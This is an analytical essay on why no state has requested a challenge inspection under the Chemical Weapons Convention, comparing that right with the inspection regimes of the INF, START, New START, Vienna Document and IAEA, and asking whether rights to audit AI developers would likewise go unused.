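# Why states rarely use challenge inspections, and whether rights to audit AI developers would go unused too

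## What is a challenge inspection, and how would one run?

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that one party to an arms control treaty can demand when it suspects another party of a violation. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any member can have international inspectors sent to a factory or military base on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right under the treaty to refuse. The negotiators meant this as a backup to the treaty's routine checks. Members have never used it, although several have accused one another of cheating. Whether a right to inspect AI laboratories and data centres would also go unused depends a good deal on why this one has, and the reasons are hard to understand without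 knowing what happens after a government requests an inspection.

### Why declared sites are not enough

A government that gives up a class of weapons risks ending up weaker than before if a rival secretly keeps some, so states want ways to check on each other. They do part of this alone, with their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which arms controllers call national technical means. These can show that a plant runs at night or that its managers are short of some ingredient, but they seldom establish what is in the reaction vessels.

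Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declares any chemical weapons it has, along with civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then visit declared sites. These routine inspections follow a schedule or a random draw and imply no accusation. But a state that means to cheat will probably do it somewhere it has not declared. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme this way. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the programme in undeclared installations at a complex whose declared facilities it had been inspecting. When ordinary information and access do not suffice, the IAEA can demand an extra inspection, called a special inspection, without waiting for any state to make an accusation. A challenge inspection under the CWC, by contrast, begins only when a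 member asks for one.

Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, argues in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that the chief purpose of the right to request a challenge inspection is deterrence. A government that expects inspectors at any site, at short notice, may decide that a secret programme is not worth starting, and the same prospect reassures everyone else. But the right deters only if an inspection can happen at any time and the inspectors have a real chance of finding something. The CWC's rules, in Article IX of the treaty and Part X of its Verification Annex, meet the first condition much better than the second.

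### The request and the vote

A worried government can begin by asking the other state for an explanation. Article IX lets it ask directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and the other state has ten days to answer. Members "should" try consultation first whenever possible, but they keep the right to request a challenge inspection without it. Many developing countries regard an inspection as a last resort, to follow only when such questions have failed, even though the text doesn't require this. Asking first can also alert a violator, who can use the ten days to clean up. But a government that goes straight to a challenge inspection can expect many others to take it as an insult.

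*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes in detail how a challenge inspection would proceed, based on a workshop in Washington where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. In it, the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned complex of about 50 buildings that produces farm chemicals and light machinery. Erehwon has not declared any of the site. The evidence is suggestive but thin. An American paediatrician, back from humanitarian work, reports that a Chamberlain worker told her a plant there was making "gas warfare agents", but she never learned his name. In an intercepted telephone call, two plant managers argue about shortages holding up an order for the Ministry of Defence, and one of the missing chemicals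 is an ingredient of nerve agents. Overhead infrared images show unusual activity at night.

That is legally enough. The requesting state must name the country, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, the treaty provisions at issue and the observer it wants to send. It must also supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, but no provision sets a standard of proof, and the state need not reveal its sources. In the scenario, the inspectors' written mandate mentions a report by a US citizen and some photographs, but not the telephone intercept. The requesting state can withhold the site's exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive, which preserves some surprise.

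The request goes simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General, who starts assembling a team, and to the Executive Council. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Abstentions and absences therefore help the requesting state. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but the threshold stays at 31, so when both sit on the Council, nine other members can let the inspection proceed by not voting to block it. It also proceeds if the Council fails to meet in time. Many of the delegates in 2002 lived in Brussels, and the workshop's participants doubted that all of them could reach The Hague, or get instructions from home, before the deadline.

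In the Chamberlain case, the American request arrives at 7:45 on a Monday morning, and the Council meets at one o'clock but lacks the votes to block the inspection. Asada calls the decision "semi-automatic", and that seems right. No member or site is exempt, and no quota limits how many inspections a state may request or have to accept. A government that wants to frustrate an inspection has little chance of doing so in the Council, and its opportunities come after the Council's decision.

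### Five days between notice and access

At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the Director-General must tell the inspected state which site they want to inspect. The state then has up to 108 hours from their landing to let them in. A government can therefore have about 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. The Chamberlain timetable uses nearly all of the time the rules allow.

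| Step | Limit under the CWC | Chamberlain scenario (July 2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Request reaches the Director-General and the Council | none | Monday 1 July, 7:45 a.m. |
| Council's chance to block ends | 12 hours after it receives the request | 1 July, 7:45 p.m. |
| Inspected state learns the site | at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival | Tuesday 2 July, 4:00 a.m. |
| First inspectors land | as soon as possible | 2 July, 5:00 p.m. |
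| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after landing | Thursday 4 July, 2:00 a.m. |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after landing | Sunday 7 July, 5:00 a.m. |
| Inspection ends | after 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more | Wednesday 10 July, 5:00 p.m. |

Some of the delay is logistical. The OPCW owns no aircraft, and the scenario's team of 30 cannot find seats on one flight, so four people go ahead and the rest follow a day later on three planes. Erehwon then exercises its right to keep the advance party at the airport until everyone has arrived and its officials have examined the equipment. Such problems have persisted since the workshop. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 member states had still not designated a point of entry at the end of May 2025. Twenty had given no usable answer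 about visas, and the OPCW had no record of the radio frequencies its inspectors could use in 107 member states.

The rest of the delay comes from bargaining over the perimeter. The requesting state draws one around the site, at least ten metres outside any building. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours from the team's landing to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the first and should normally stay close to it. The two sides negotiate at the airport and then at the site. If they have not agreed 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's perimeter stands. Erehwon proposes a larger area, bounded by the far sides of a road, a railway and a river. OPCW headquarters tells the team to accept it within the hour, except for one riverbank. Erehwon does not agree until nine that evening.

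A bigger perimeter opens more ground to inspection, but it can also make a violation easier to hide. Inspectors who don't know exactly which building matters have a larger area to search in the same number of hours, and a violator has more places inside the perimeter to put whatever it has moved. Inspectors may also have to watch from farther away while they wait. But arguing over the perimeter has a drawback too, because nobody independent is watching the gates while the whole team is still at the airport.

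Watching the gates is the main safeguard during the wait. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the inspected state has to start recording every vehicle that leaves. According to Tucker, the OPCW had no faith in this procedure, since a violator would be keeping the log on itself. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They film the exits, keep traffic logs and may look into departing trucks, but the host can negotiate how much they see. They have no right to search people leaving the site, their private cars, or anything going in. In one trial inspection of a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed while inspectors stood at the gate, and dozens of vehicles drove out. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks loaded with drums.

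While they wait, the inspectors may also take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent from a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter. This is potentially one of their better tools, because chemical weapons are hard to make without some telltale compound escaping, and the inspected state cannot keep the team out of the band.

Asada, in Thakur and Haru, reports a common view among arms control experts that a five-day delay is tolerable, because nerve and blister agents leave traces in a reaction vessel that survive even thorough cleaning. The argument holds for vessels that inspectors are allowed to reach and test, but it is much weaker for production records, a computer disk or a few shells, all of which can be driven away in a car. It also depends on how much cheating one hopes to catch. American officials have sometimes defined adequate verification as detecting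 a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it, and some of the CWC's negotiators reportedly had about one tonne of agent in mind. A plant working on that scale would be hard to hide in five days. However, a terrorist group, or a state supplying one, would need much less than a tonne, and the treaty's ban has no such threshold.

Negotiators created challenge inspections for undeclared sites, but those sites get the slowest timetable. At most declared facilities, the inspected state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and may then spend no more than three hours on briefing and discussion before letting it in. At Chamberlain, by contrast, the briefing ends at 5 a.m. on Thursday, and the inspectors spend exactly three days after that outside the fence.

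### Eighty-four hours inside the fence

The 84 hours run continuously, day and night. The scenario's inspectors rotate through eight hours of inspecting, eight of writing up and eight of sleep, and three or four small groups are always occupied with watching the gates and key buildings. On the second day they learn that Erehwon has told the entire workforce to stay at home. Its officials call this a courtesy that will let the team move about more freely. But it leaves the manager of the complex as the only member of the site staff to interview, and the inspectors lose time at several buildings because the keys are hard to find.

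The inspected state must give inspectors access within the requested perimeter, but the two sides negotiate how much inspectors see of any particular building. These negotiated limits, called managed access, are meant to protect military or commercial secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host can clear papers from desks, shroud equipment and switch off computers. It can offer a random selection of rooms instead of all of them or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

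There is some evidence that managed access can work. Britain ran a series of trial challenge inspections at its own government sites, and John Walker of the Foreign Office described the results to the 2002 workshop. In his experience, owners who prepared carefully could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. But Britain had nothing to hide and had an interest in making the exercise succeed. Other workshop participants in Tucker were less positive, and pointed out that managed access is meant to benefit the inspected state and gives inspectors little or nothing. According to the workshop's summary, a host may use a particular technique only if the inspection team agrees to it. But a team that refuses has to spend part of its 84 hours arguing.

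Erehwon shows how a government might exploit this. On the third day the inspectors reach a research laboratory of 15 rooms. Their escorts cite confidential government work and let them enter only five, drawn at random by number. The five rooms are empty, dimly lit and fitted with fume hoods. On the way out the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area along the central corridor and asks to see it. The escorts refuse because the draw did not include it. Random selection is sensible for a row of identical storage bunkers, where any few represent the rest, but it works poorly in a laboratory where one room differs from the others. If a single room out of 15 holds the evidence, a random draw of five will miss it two times in three. Several participants thought the team should have insisted on walking through the whole building with the doors open before picking its five.

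Chemical analysis is supposed to defeat such tactics. The team brings a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its components and identifies each by the pattern of fragments it breaks into. Unpacking, calibrating and testing it takes four to six hours, and some compounds need further preparation before the machine can detect them. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse on site at most two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste water samples. That is at most seven samples for a 700-acre complex. To be confident of a result before they leave, inspectors need to collect samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which means within the first day and a half.

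The software used to analyze samples also limits what inspectors can learn. The treaty lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, the first of which covers warfare agents such as sarin and mustard, and their precursors, that have little or no peaceful use. A full spectrometer reading would also reveal the company's other chemicals, so the OPCW uses "blinding" programs that suppress part of the output, at one of five levels that the team has to negotiate with the host. At the highest level, the screen shows only whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical. The analyst cannot see which chemical it is, whether the match with the reference library is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. Changing to a less restrictive level during an inspection in practice means bringing a second machine. The software reports only chemicals on the schedules, so it would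 miss a newly invented agent, and the team would have to send a suspicious sample to an outside laboratory. The workshop suggested a simpler way to protect trade secrets, by doing every analysis in full while the host's representatives watch.

On the last day at Chamberlain, the inspectors ask for samples from some drums that seem to hold chemical waste. With at most 17 hours left, Erehwon refuses and instead offers effluent from the waste-treatment plant, on condition that the inspectors use blinding. Their instrument detects nothing in the effluent.

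The requesting state may have an observer present during the inspection if the inspected state accepts one. The observer can make recommendations, which the inspectors are free to ignore, and has a right to hear how the work is going. Erehwon puts the American observer on a separate floor of the airport hotel, with military police at the stairs. Restricting an observer too tightly may backfire on the host. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had instructions to gather intelligence and tried so hard to do so that the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

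The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and show the inspected state a draft of the final one within 20 days. The report has to cover how much access they got as well as what they found, so any obstruction is at least recorded. It then goes to the Executive Council, which "addresses" any concern about whether a violation occurred. The verb was deliberately vague. Asada explains in Thakur and Haru that the United States strongly opposed letting the Council rule on guilt during the negotiations, and the treaty gives it no express power to do so. The Council also considers whether the requesting state abused its right, and if so whether it should bear some of the cost. In the scenario, Erehwon's deputy foreign minister argues that the inspection was frivolous because it found no credible evidence, and that Washington should pay Erehwon's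 expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages.

### Where national law narrows access

The treaty gives a member no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the inspected state must allow only the greatest degree of access possible "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and on searches and seizures. The clause matters most in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. If the owner of an American plant refuses entry, the government has to obtain a criminal warrant stating the place and purpose of the search. If several companies share the site, it needs a separate warrant for each one that refuses. Tucker notes that most other countries have no such requirement. Japan relies on a fine for owners who refuse, so an owner could pay it and still keep the inspectors out.

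Asada reads the treaty to mean that a state does not breach it if its courts withhold a warrant. This spares governments from choosing between their constitution and their international obligations, but somewhat disadvantages the inspectors. Another sentence in the treaty forbids states to use the clause to conceal a violation, though he doubts this prohibition would achieve much in practice.

Two American rules go beyond what the treaty allows. Section 307 of the 1998 act that put the CWC into US law lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security interests. As Asada, in Thakur and Haru, points out, a President who used this power against a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach. The Senate had imposed the other rule a year earlier, as a condition of ratification. It required the President to certify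 that no sample collected in the United States under the treaty would go to a laboratory outside the country. In an ordinary case that might do little harm, since inspectors can run their own tests on site. The rule matters more where the field instrument is least useful, with samples taken late and with suspected new agents missing from the schedules. In those cases, the laboratory confirming the result would have to be in the accused state.

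The rules for inspecting a foreign base depend on whether the host country belongs to the treaty. If it doesn't, the member with troops there must take all necessary measures to get inspectors onto the base, but if the host government refuses to let them in, the member need only show that it tried. If both countries belong, the member must admit the inspectors, even if the two are enemies. Cuba could request an inspection of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and the United States would have to let the team onto the base, with Cuba helping the team reach it.

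### No requests since 1997

Governments expected challenge inspections to be used. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who also contributed to Thakur and Haru, recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year once the treaty was in operation. Experts who met in Washington a decade later thought one or two a year would be healthy. By then inspectors had carried out hundreds of routine inspections but no challenge inspections, and the participants conceded that the procedure could no longer be considered a normal part of the system.

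The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty. At the treaty's first review conference in 2003, it said that Iran had already stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent, and it also voiced concern about Sudan. Cuba had accused the United States over Guantánamo. None of these governments asked for an inspection. The usual explanations are the difficulty of proving a violation, fear of retaliation, and the political relationships between particular states.

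States have practised challenge inspections, so lack of practice doesn't obviously explain why they rarely use them. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trials, though with teams of about ten, far smaller than a site like Chamberlain would need. The trials revealed problems that governments could fix. In Brazil, for example, the team had Spanish speakers but no Portuguese speakers, and understood about three-quarters of what it heard. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and in May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to rehearse complex scenarios with live chemical agents.

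OPCW inspectors sometimes visit undeclared sites under mandates other than a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) records visits to eight such locations in Syria, made jointly with officials of the new Syrian government. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) ranked the challenge inspection among the treaty's "key deterrent elements", but on 7 July 2025 OPCW's Director-General informed the Executive Council that no member had requested one since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

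## Which intrusive inspections do states use?

Intrusiveness alone cannot explain why no government has requested a challenge inspection. In years when the CWC's right went unused, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's countries to count the warheads on nuclear missiles. European governments were so keen to inspect one another's armies that they tended to use up the year's allowance of inspections early. These inspections differ from challenge inspections more in who sends the inspectors and what their arrival implies about the host than in how much they see.

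### Missile inspections between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. An American ambassador quoted in *Disarmament Diplomacy* described its inspection regime as one of "unparalleled intrusiveness". According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), inspectors began by checking every declared facility, 133 in the former Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants. Americans lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

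Short-notice inspections were the INF inspections most like challenge inspections. Each side could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in all. The host had to get a team of up to ten people to the site within nine hours, and the team could stay at most 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. (In the Chamberlain scenario, CWC inspectors waited 108 hours after landing.) The inspecting side did not have to suspect anything. An American speaker in a National Academies publication said his government could call a short-notice inspection "for whatever reason", and could even go back to a closed base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly about to become a sanatorium.

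Both sides made full use of the right. Each carried out 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years and, according to a tally from the Federation of American Scientists, 105 by June 1994, the maximum allowed by then. The thirteen-year totals, 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors, are a poorer guide because they include several other kinds of inspection, such as visits to watch missiles being destroyed. Only 105 of the 749 inspections that the United States had carried out by June 1994 were at short notice.

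The treaty also let inspectors check one specific suspicion without anybody having to voice it. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases from the banned SS-20 missile to the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 a special team measured both types at Soviet bases to set a benchmark. After that, inspectors at a converted base could measure the canisters from outside, and if a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Even when every reading was normal, the inspectors could pick one canister at random for opening, so a Soviet commander had no reason to take the request as an accusation.

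These inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), records that the United States voiced concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. The right to inspect had lapsed before this dispute, so the INF record cannot show whether either government would have kept inspecting during a serious accusation.

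START, the treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces, was in force from December 1994 until 5 December 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. It had twelve types of inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* counts 28 of these inspections a year as short-notice: ten to check the number of warheads on a missile, three at formerly declared facilities, and fifteen shared between declared facilities and "suspect sites". Despite their name, suspect-site inspections differed from challenge inspections because the parties had listed the sites in the treaty's database beforehand. Any inspection of one was part of the round held every year while the treaty was in force.

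New START, which replaced START in 2011, set a quota of 18 inspections a year for each side. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. The cut from START was smaller than it looks, because a Type One inspection combined two kinds of inspection that START had counted separately. The host first declared how many warheads sat on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, but had to cover each one separately so that the inspectors could still count them.

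The United States and Russia used their New START inspections at a similar pace. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in 2012 that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later. By October of the second treaty year, with about four months left, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* gives the pace before the COVID-19 pandemic as 18 visits a year. If that is correct, inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

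New START inspections first stopped during the pandemic, when both sides agreed to a halt. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia complained about reciprocal access. In February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then barred Russian inspectors from American bases, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without inspections having resumed.

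This failure differed from the CWC's because Washington wanted to inspect and kept saying so, but Moscow would not let the inspectors in. Inspections had been easy to request because each side got something in return, but this reciprocity also let either government end them for both.

The loss was limited. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought Russia may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment relied on national technical means. Inspections would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it, because they covered at most ten missiles a year.

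### How a "doubt" became a formality in Europe

Under the missile treaties, states never had to accuse each other of a violation to carry out an inspection. The European arrangements did require an accusation, at least formally, so they are the closer comparison with the CWC.

Thirty-five states agreed at Stockholm in September 1986 to warn one another of large military exercises, so that nobody could use one as cover for a surprise attack. They had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state could send inspectors by land or air to check, and the other state had no right to refuse. The State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* notes that a deal became possible only late that summer, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept on-site inspection.

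Officials also called inspections under the Stockholm measures challenge inspections, and states used them. In an early study of how the measures worked, Schärli counted 18 and found from the inspectors' reports that governments had been willing to follow the rules in all of them, though the conduct of some was rumoured to have fallen short of the agreement's spirit. On 7 December 1990 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the challenge regime had become "a routine and regular part" of the agreement (Hansard 1990). By contrast, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation negotiating the CWC, wrote that same month in *Inspections on Request* that the CWC's negotiators had originally thought of challenge inspections as "rather dramatic measures of last resort".

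The first Vienna Document, which built on the Stockholm measures in 1990, still had the language of accusation. In the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a state may request an inspection where another's compliance "is in doubt", and it must give its reasons. So the requirement lost its force in practice while it was still on the page. The neighbouring paragraphs help to explain how. The state receiving the request has to say yes, and a dispute over whether the reasons are valid cannot prevent or delay the inspection. The requesting state therefore has to write something down, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone. (A state that requests a CWC challenge inspection risks having the Executive Council call its request frivolous or abusive.)

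The document also says that no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. This limit seems to have encouraged inspections, because a state that waits may find that others have already used all three. A 2010 article by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the document, refers to "the usual run on inspections" at the beginning of the year. Because this rush happens every year, observers can infer very little about a state from a request to inspect it.

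Frequent use has kept the inspection right in practice, but it has not made it a very good alarm, because the quota may be gone when a state has a real worry. A state that has received three inspections by February can refuse any more until the next January. The OSCE article criticized this and also noted that the troop movements before the 2008 war in Georgia were too small to require the host to invite observers. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April and December 2021, numerous states turned to a different part of the document, which let them call a meeting of all the members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*.

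Vienna Document inspectors also see less than CWC inspectors would. They can survey an area of countryside large enough for an army exercise, but the host may keep them out of military installations, vehicles and other sensitive points. States may be willing to accept these inspections partly for this reason.

### Inspections that an inspectorate starts

The CWC's routine inspections come closest to a controlled comparison with its challenge inspections, because the treaty, inspectorate and member governments are the same. In Thakur and Haru, Robert Mathews reports that members agreed on 132 inspections of the chemical industry for each of 2002 and 2003. He found that most such inspections had gone smoothly, with the host's full cooperation. Members did argue about where inspectors should go. The 2003 programme included 60 inspections, up from 32, at general chemical plants that make none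 of the listed chemicals of concern, and Pakistan objected that this should not come at the expense of riskier sites. But members were arguing about how to divide up a programme that everybody expected to go ahead. A government could not infer much from being selected, because so many others were selected too.

Routine inspections don't cover undeclared sites, though. The IAEA has gone further towards covering them without requiring an accusation. Governments strengthened the agency's safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, and states can now adopt an Additional Protocol. This gives the agency "complementary access", which lets it visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities at short notice, even if it doesn't suspect a violation.

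Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the IAEA looks for hidden facilities. It combines voluntary tips from national intelligence services with its own analysis to identify a suspect site, then investigates. He finds that such investigations happen much more often under Additional Protocols, because starting one is politically easier. Suspicion may well be the reason for a particular visit, but the agency doesn't have to say so, and the government that supplied the tip need not be named. Under the CWC's procedure, by contrast, the request names the state that made it.

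Complementary access is a small part of the IAEA's routine verification work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, so a state under safeguards is used to seeing inspectors. Baker notes that the strengthened system has had no known major failure, whereas the earlier one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has an obvious reason not to adopt it.

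### What the used rights have in common

The table sets these inspections beside the CWC's challenge inspection.

| Inspection | Who triggers it | Does it imply an accusation? | Quota | Reciprocal? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice, 1988–2001 | Either party | No | 20, then 15, then 10 a year for each side | Yes | Full quota to June 1994, 105 by each side |
| START short-notice, 1994–2009 | Either party | No, even at listed "suspect sites" | 28 a year for each side | Yes | Every year |
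| New START, 2011–2026 | Either party | No | 18 a year for each side | Yes | About 18 a year until the pandemic, then none |
| Stockholm and Vienna Documents, from 1986 | Any participating state | On paper in 1990, hardly in practice | A state need accept only three a year (1990 text) | Yes, any member can inspect any other | Routine by 1990; a yearly rush by 2010 |
| CWC routine industry inspection | OPCW | No | Members agree a yearly programme | No | 132 planned for 2002 and for 2003 |
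| IAEA complementary access | IAEA | No | No fixed number | No | Much more frequent than visits to suspect sites under older agreements |
| CWC challenge inspection | Any member | Yes | None | Only if the accused makes its own request | Never |

The challenge inspection is the only one in the table that requires a government to make an accusation that others will take seriously. It also has no quota, so a member loses nothing by waiting another year. Under the missile treaties and the Vienna Document, inspections not used by the end of the year expired.

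A larger set of agreements gives some support to the idea that institutions matter here, but only limited evidence about how often states use inspections. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University invited about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students to work for two days with its database of arms control agreements, partly to draw lessons for AI. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 verification mechanisms by who carries them out. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases (95 percent). In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 53 percent of cases, a body created by the treaty inspects them in 26 percent, and an existing outside body does so in 21 percent.

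Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who describe the same 99 mechanisms for the Centre, count 33. Neither group explains the difference, but it does not affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms. The two accounts otherwise match. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that 47.4 percent of the multilateral mechanisms and 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones use international inspectors. They suggest that two states can inspect each other, but that an agreement with many members needs a secretariat, whose findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

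International bodies run only 21 percent of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that verify compliance after a challenge. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credible institutions matter in adversarial cases, which may be why negotiators gave international bodies this role. But the data only cover what agreements provide for, so a right that nobody has ever used counts the same as one used every month. The data also classify mechanisms by who inspects, while the difficulty with the CWC is that a government has to request the challenge inspection. No government has done so, even though the OPCW's neutral inspectors would carry it out.

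### What can be learned from zero requests?

No dispute under the CWC has led to a request for a challenge inspection. This makes it hard to find out whether weak evidence or fear of retaliation holds governments back, because one would normally compare disputes that led to a request with those that did not. Suppose that in one dispute the accuser had poor evidence, in another it feared a counter-request, and in a third the accused was an ally's friend. None of the three led to a request, so one cannot tell from them which obstacle mattered most, or whether removing one would have been enough.

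If a government had strong evidence of a violation and still did not request an inspection, weak evidence cannot explain that case, though it might explain others. A perfect deterrent would also lead to no requests, because there would be no violations to inspect. The repeated public accusations make it hard to believe that deterrence is the whole explanation. But an accusation doesn't prove a violation, and the right to inspect may have deterred some programmes that nobody ever heard about.

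Comparing different regimes provides only a little of the missing variation. Three of the table's seven rows involve essentially the same two powers, under treaties that borrowed heavily from one another. The regimes also differ in several ways at once. The missile inspections were reciprocal, had quotas, carried no accusation and went only to listed sites, where inspectors counted large objects. Any one of these features might explain why states used the inspections, or all of them might have been necessary.

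Changes within a single regime are more informative, because the rules stay fixed while other conditions change. The New START inspections ended when relations between the two governments collapsed, even though they had never implied an accusation. Removing the accusation is evidently not enough to keep inspections going when one side no longer wants the treaty to work. The Stockholm inspections became routine even though the rules still referred to doubt about compliance, so a formal requirement to express suspicion need not stop states from using an inspection right. But the Cold War was ending in those same four years, and better relations may have made it easier for governments to inspect each other regardless of the rules.

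## Does the burden of evidence hold accusers back?

Legally, a government needs very little evidence to request a challenge inspection, since the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no standard of proof. Under Article IX, members must refrain from "unfounded" requests, but the OPCW's Director-General must help a state fix an incomplete request. In practice, though, a request can reveal how the accuser got its information, and the inspectors may not know which building to search. If they find nothing, much of the public may conclude that the accused state is innocent, even if it is cheating.

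### A low bar in law, a higher one in politics

Jonathan Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007), lists the Executive Council's power to block a request among the reasons governments might hesitate. The risk was small for an American request. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that ten of the Council's 41 seats belong to the group of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Nine members are enough to save a request even when the accused state also has a seat, so the other nine members of the group could save an American request by themselves.

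In May 1997 members adopted a list of indicators to help the Council judge, after an inspection, whether the request was abusive. But the experts at the 2002 Washington workshop expected such a finding to need a two-thirds majority, and the only penalty Article IX specifies is making the requesting state pay part of the inspection's cost.

The political bar is higher than the legal one. Asada, in Thakur and Haru, quotes a South African delegate who said in 2000 that a challenge inspection amounts to telling another state, "I am pretty sure you are cheating". A government that says this will have to defend it, whatever the treaty requires. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, warned that the requesting state's burden of proof would grow the longer nobody used the procedure. A year later, the workshop's participants thought this had already happened.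 After five years without a request, people had come to expect the first inspection to expose a clear violation.

### Protecting the source and finding the building

Asada points out that a request may show the accused state, and other potential violators, what sources the accuser has. In the Chamberlain scenario, the mandate mentions a US citizen's report only briefly, but that might be enough for Erehwon to find the worker who talked to the paediatrician. It could look up which Americans had recently left the country and whom they had met. A very precise request is also risky, because if inspectors went straight to one building out of 50, the managers would suspect that someone had been listening to their calls.

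The workshop's participants assumed that anything a government told the Executive Council was likely to leak, because delegates generally pass what they hear to their capitals. If the accused state had a seat on the Council, it would presumably receive a copy of the request without a leak. According to the membership list in Tucker, China, Iran, Russia and Sudan all had seats in 2002, and by 2007 the United States had publicly accused all four of violating the treaty.

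The workshop suggested giving different audiences different amounts of information. The request to the Council could be vague and rely as far as possible on press reports and other public material. The requesting state's observer could then brief the inspectors in confidence on where to look, and the inspectors would leave the intelligence out of their report.

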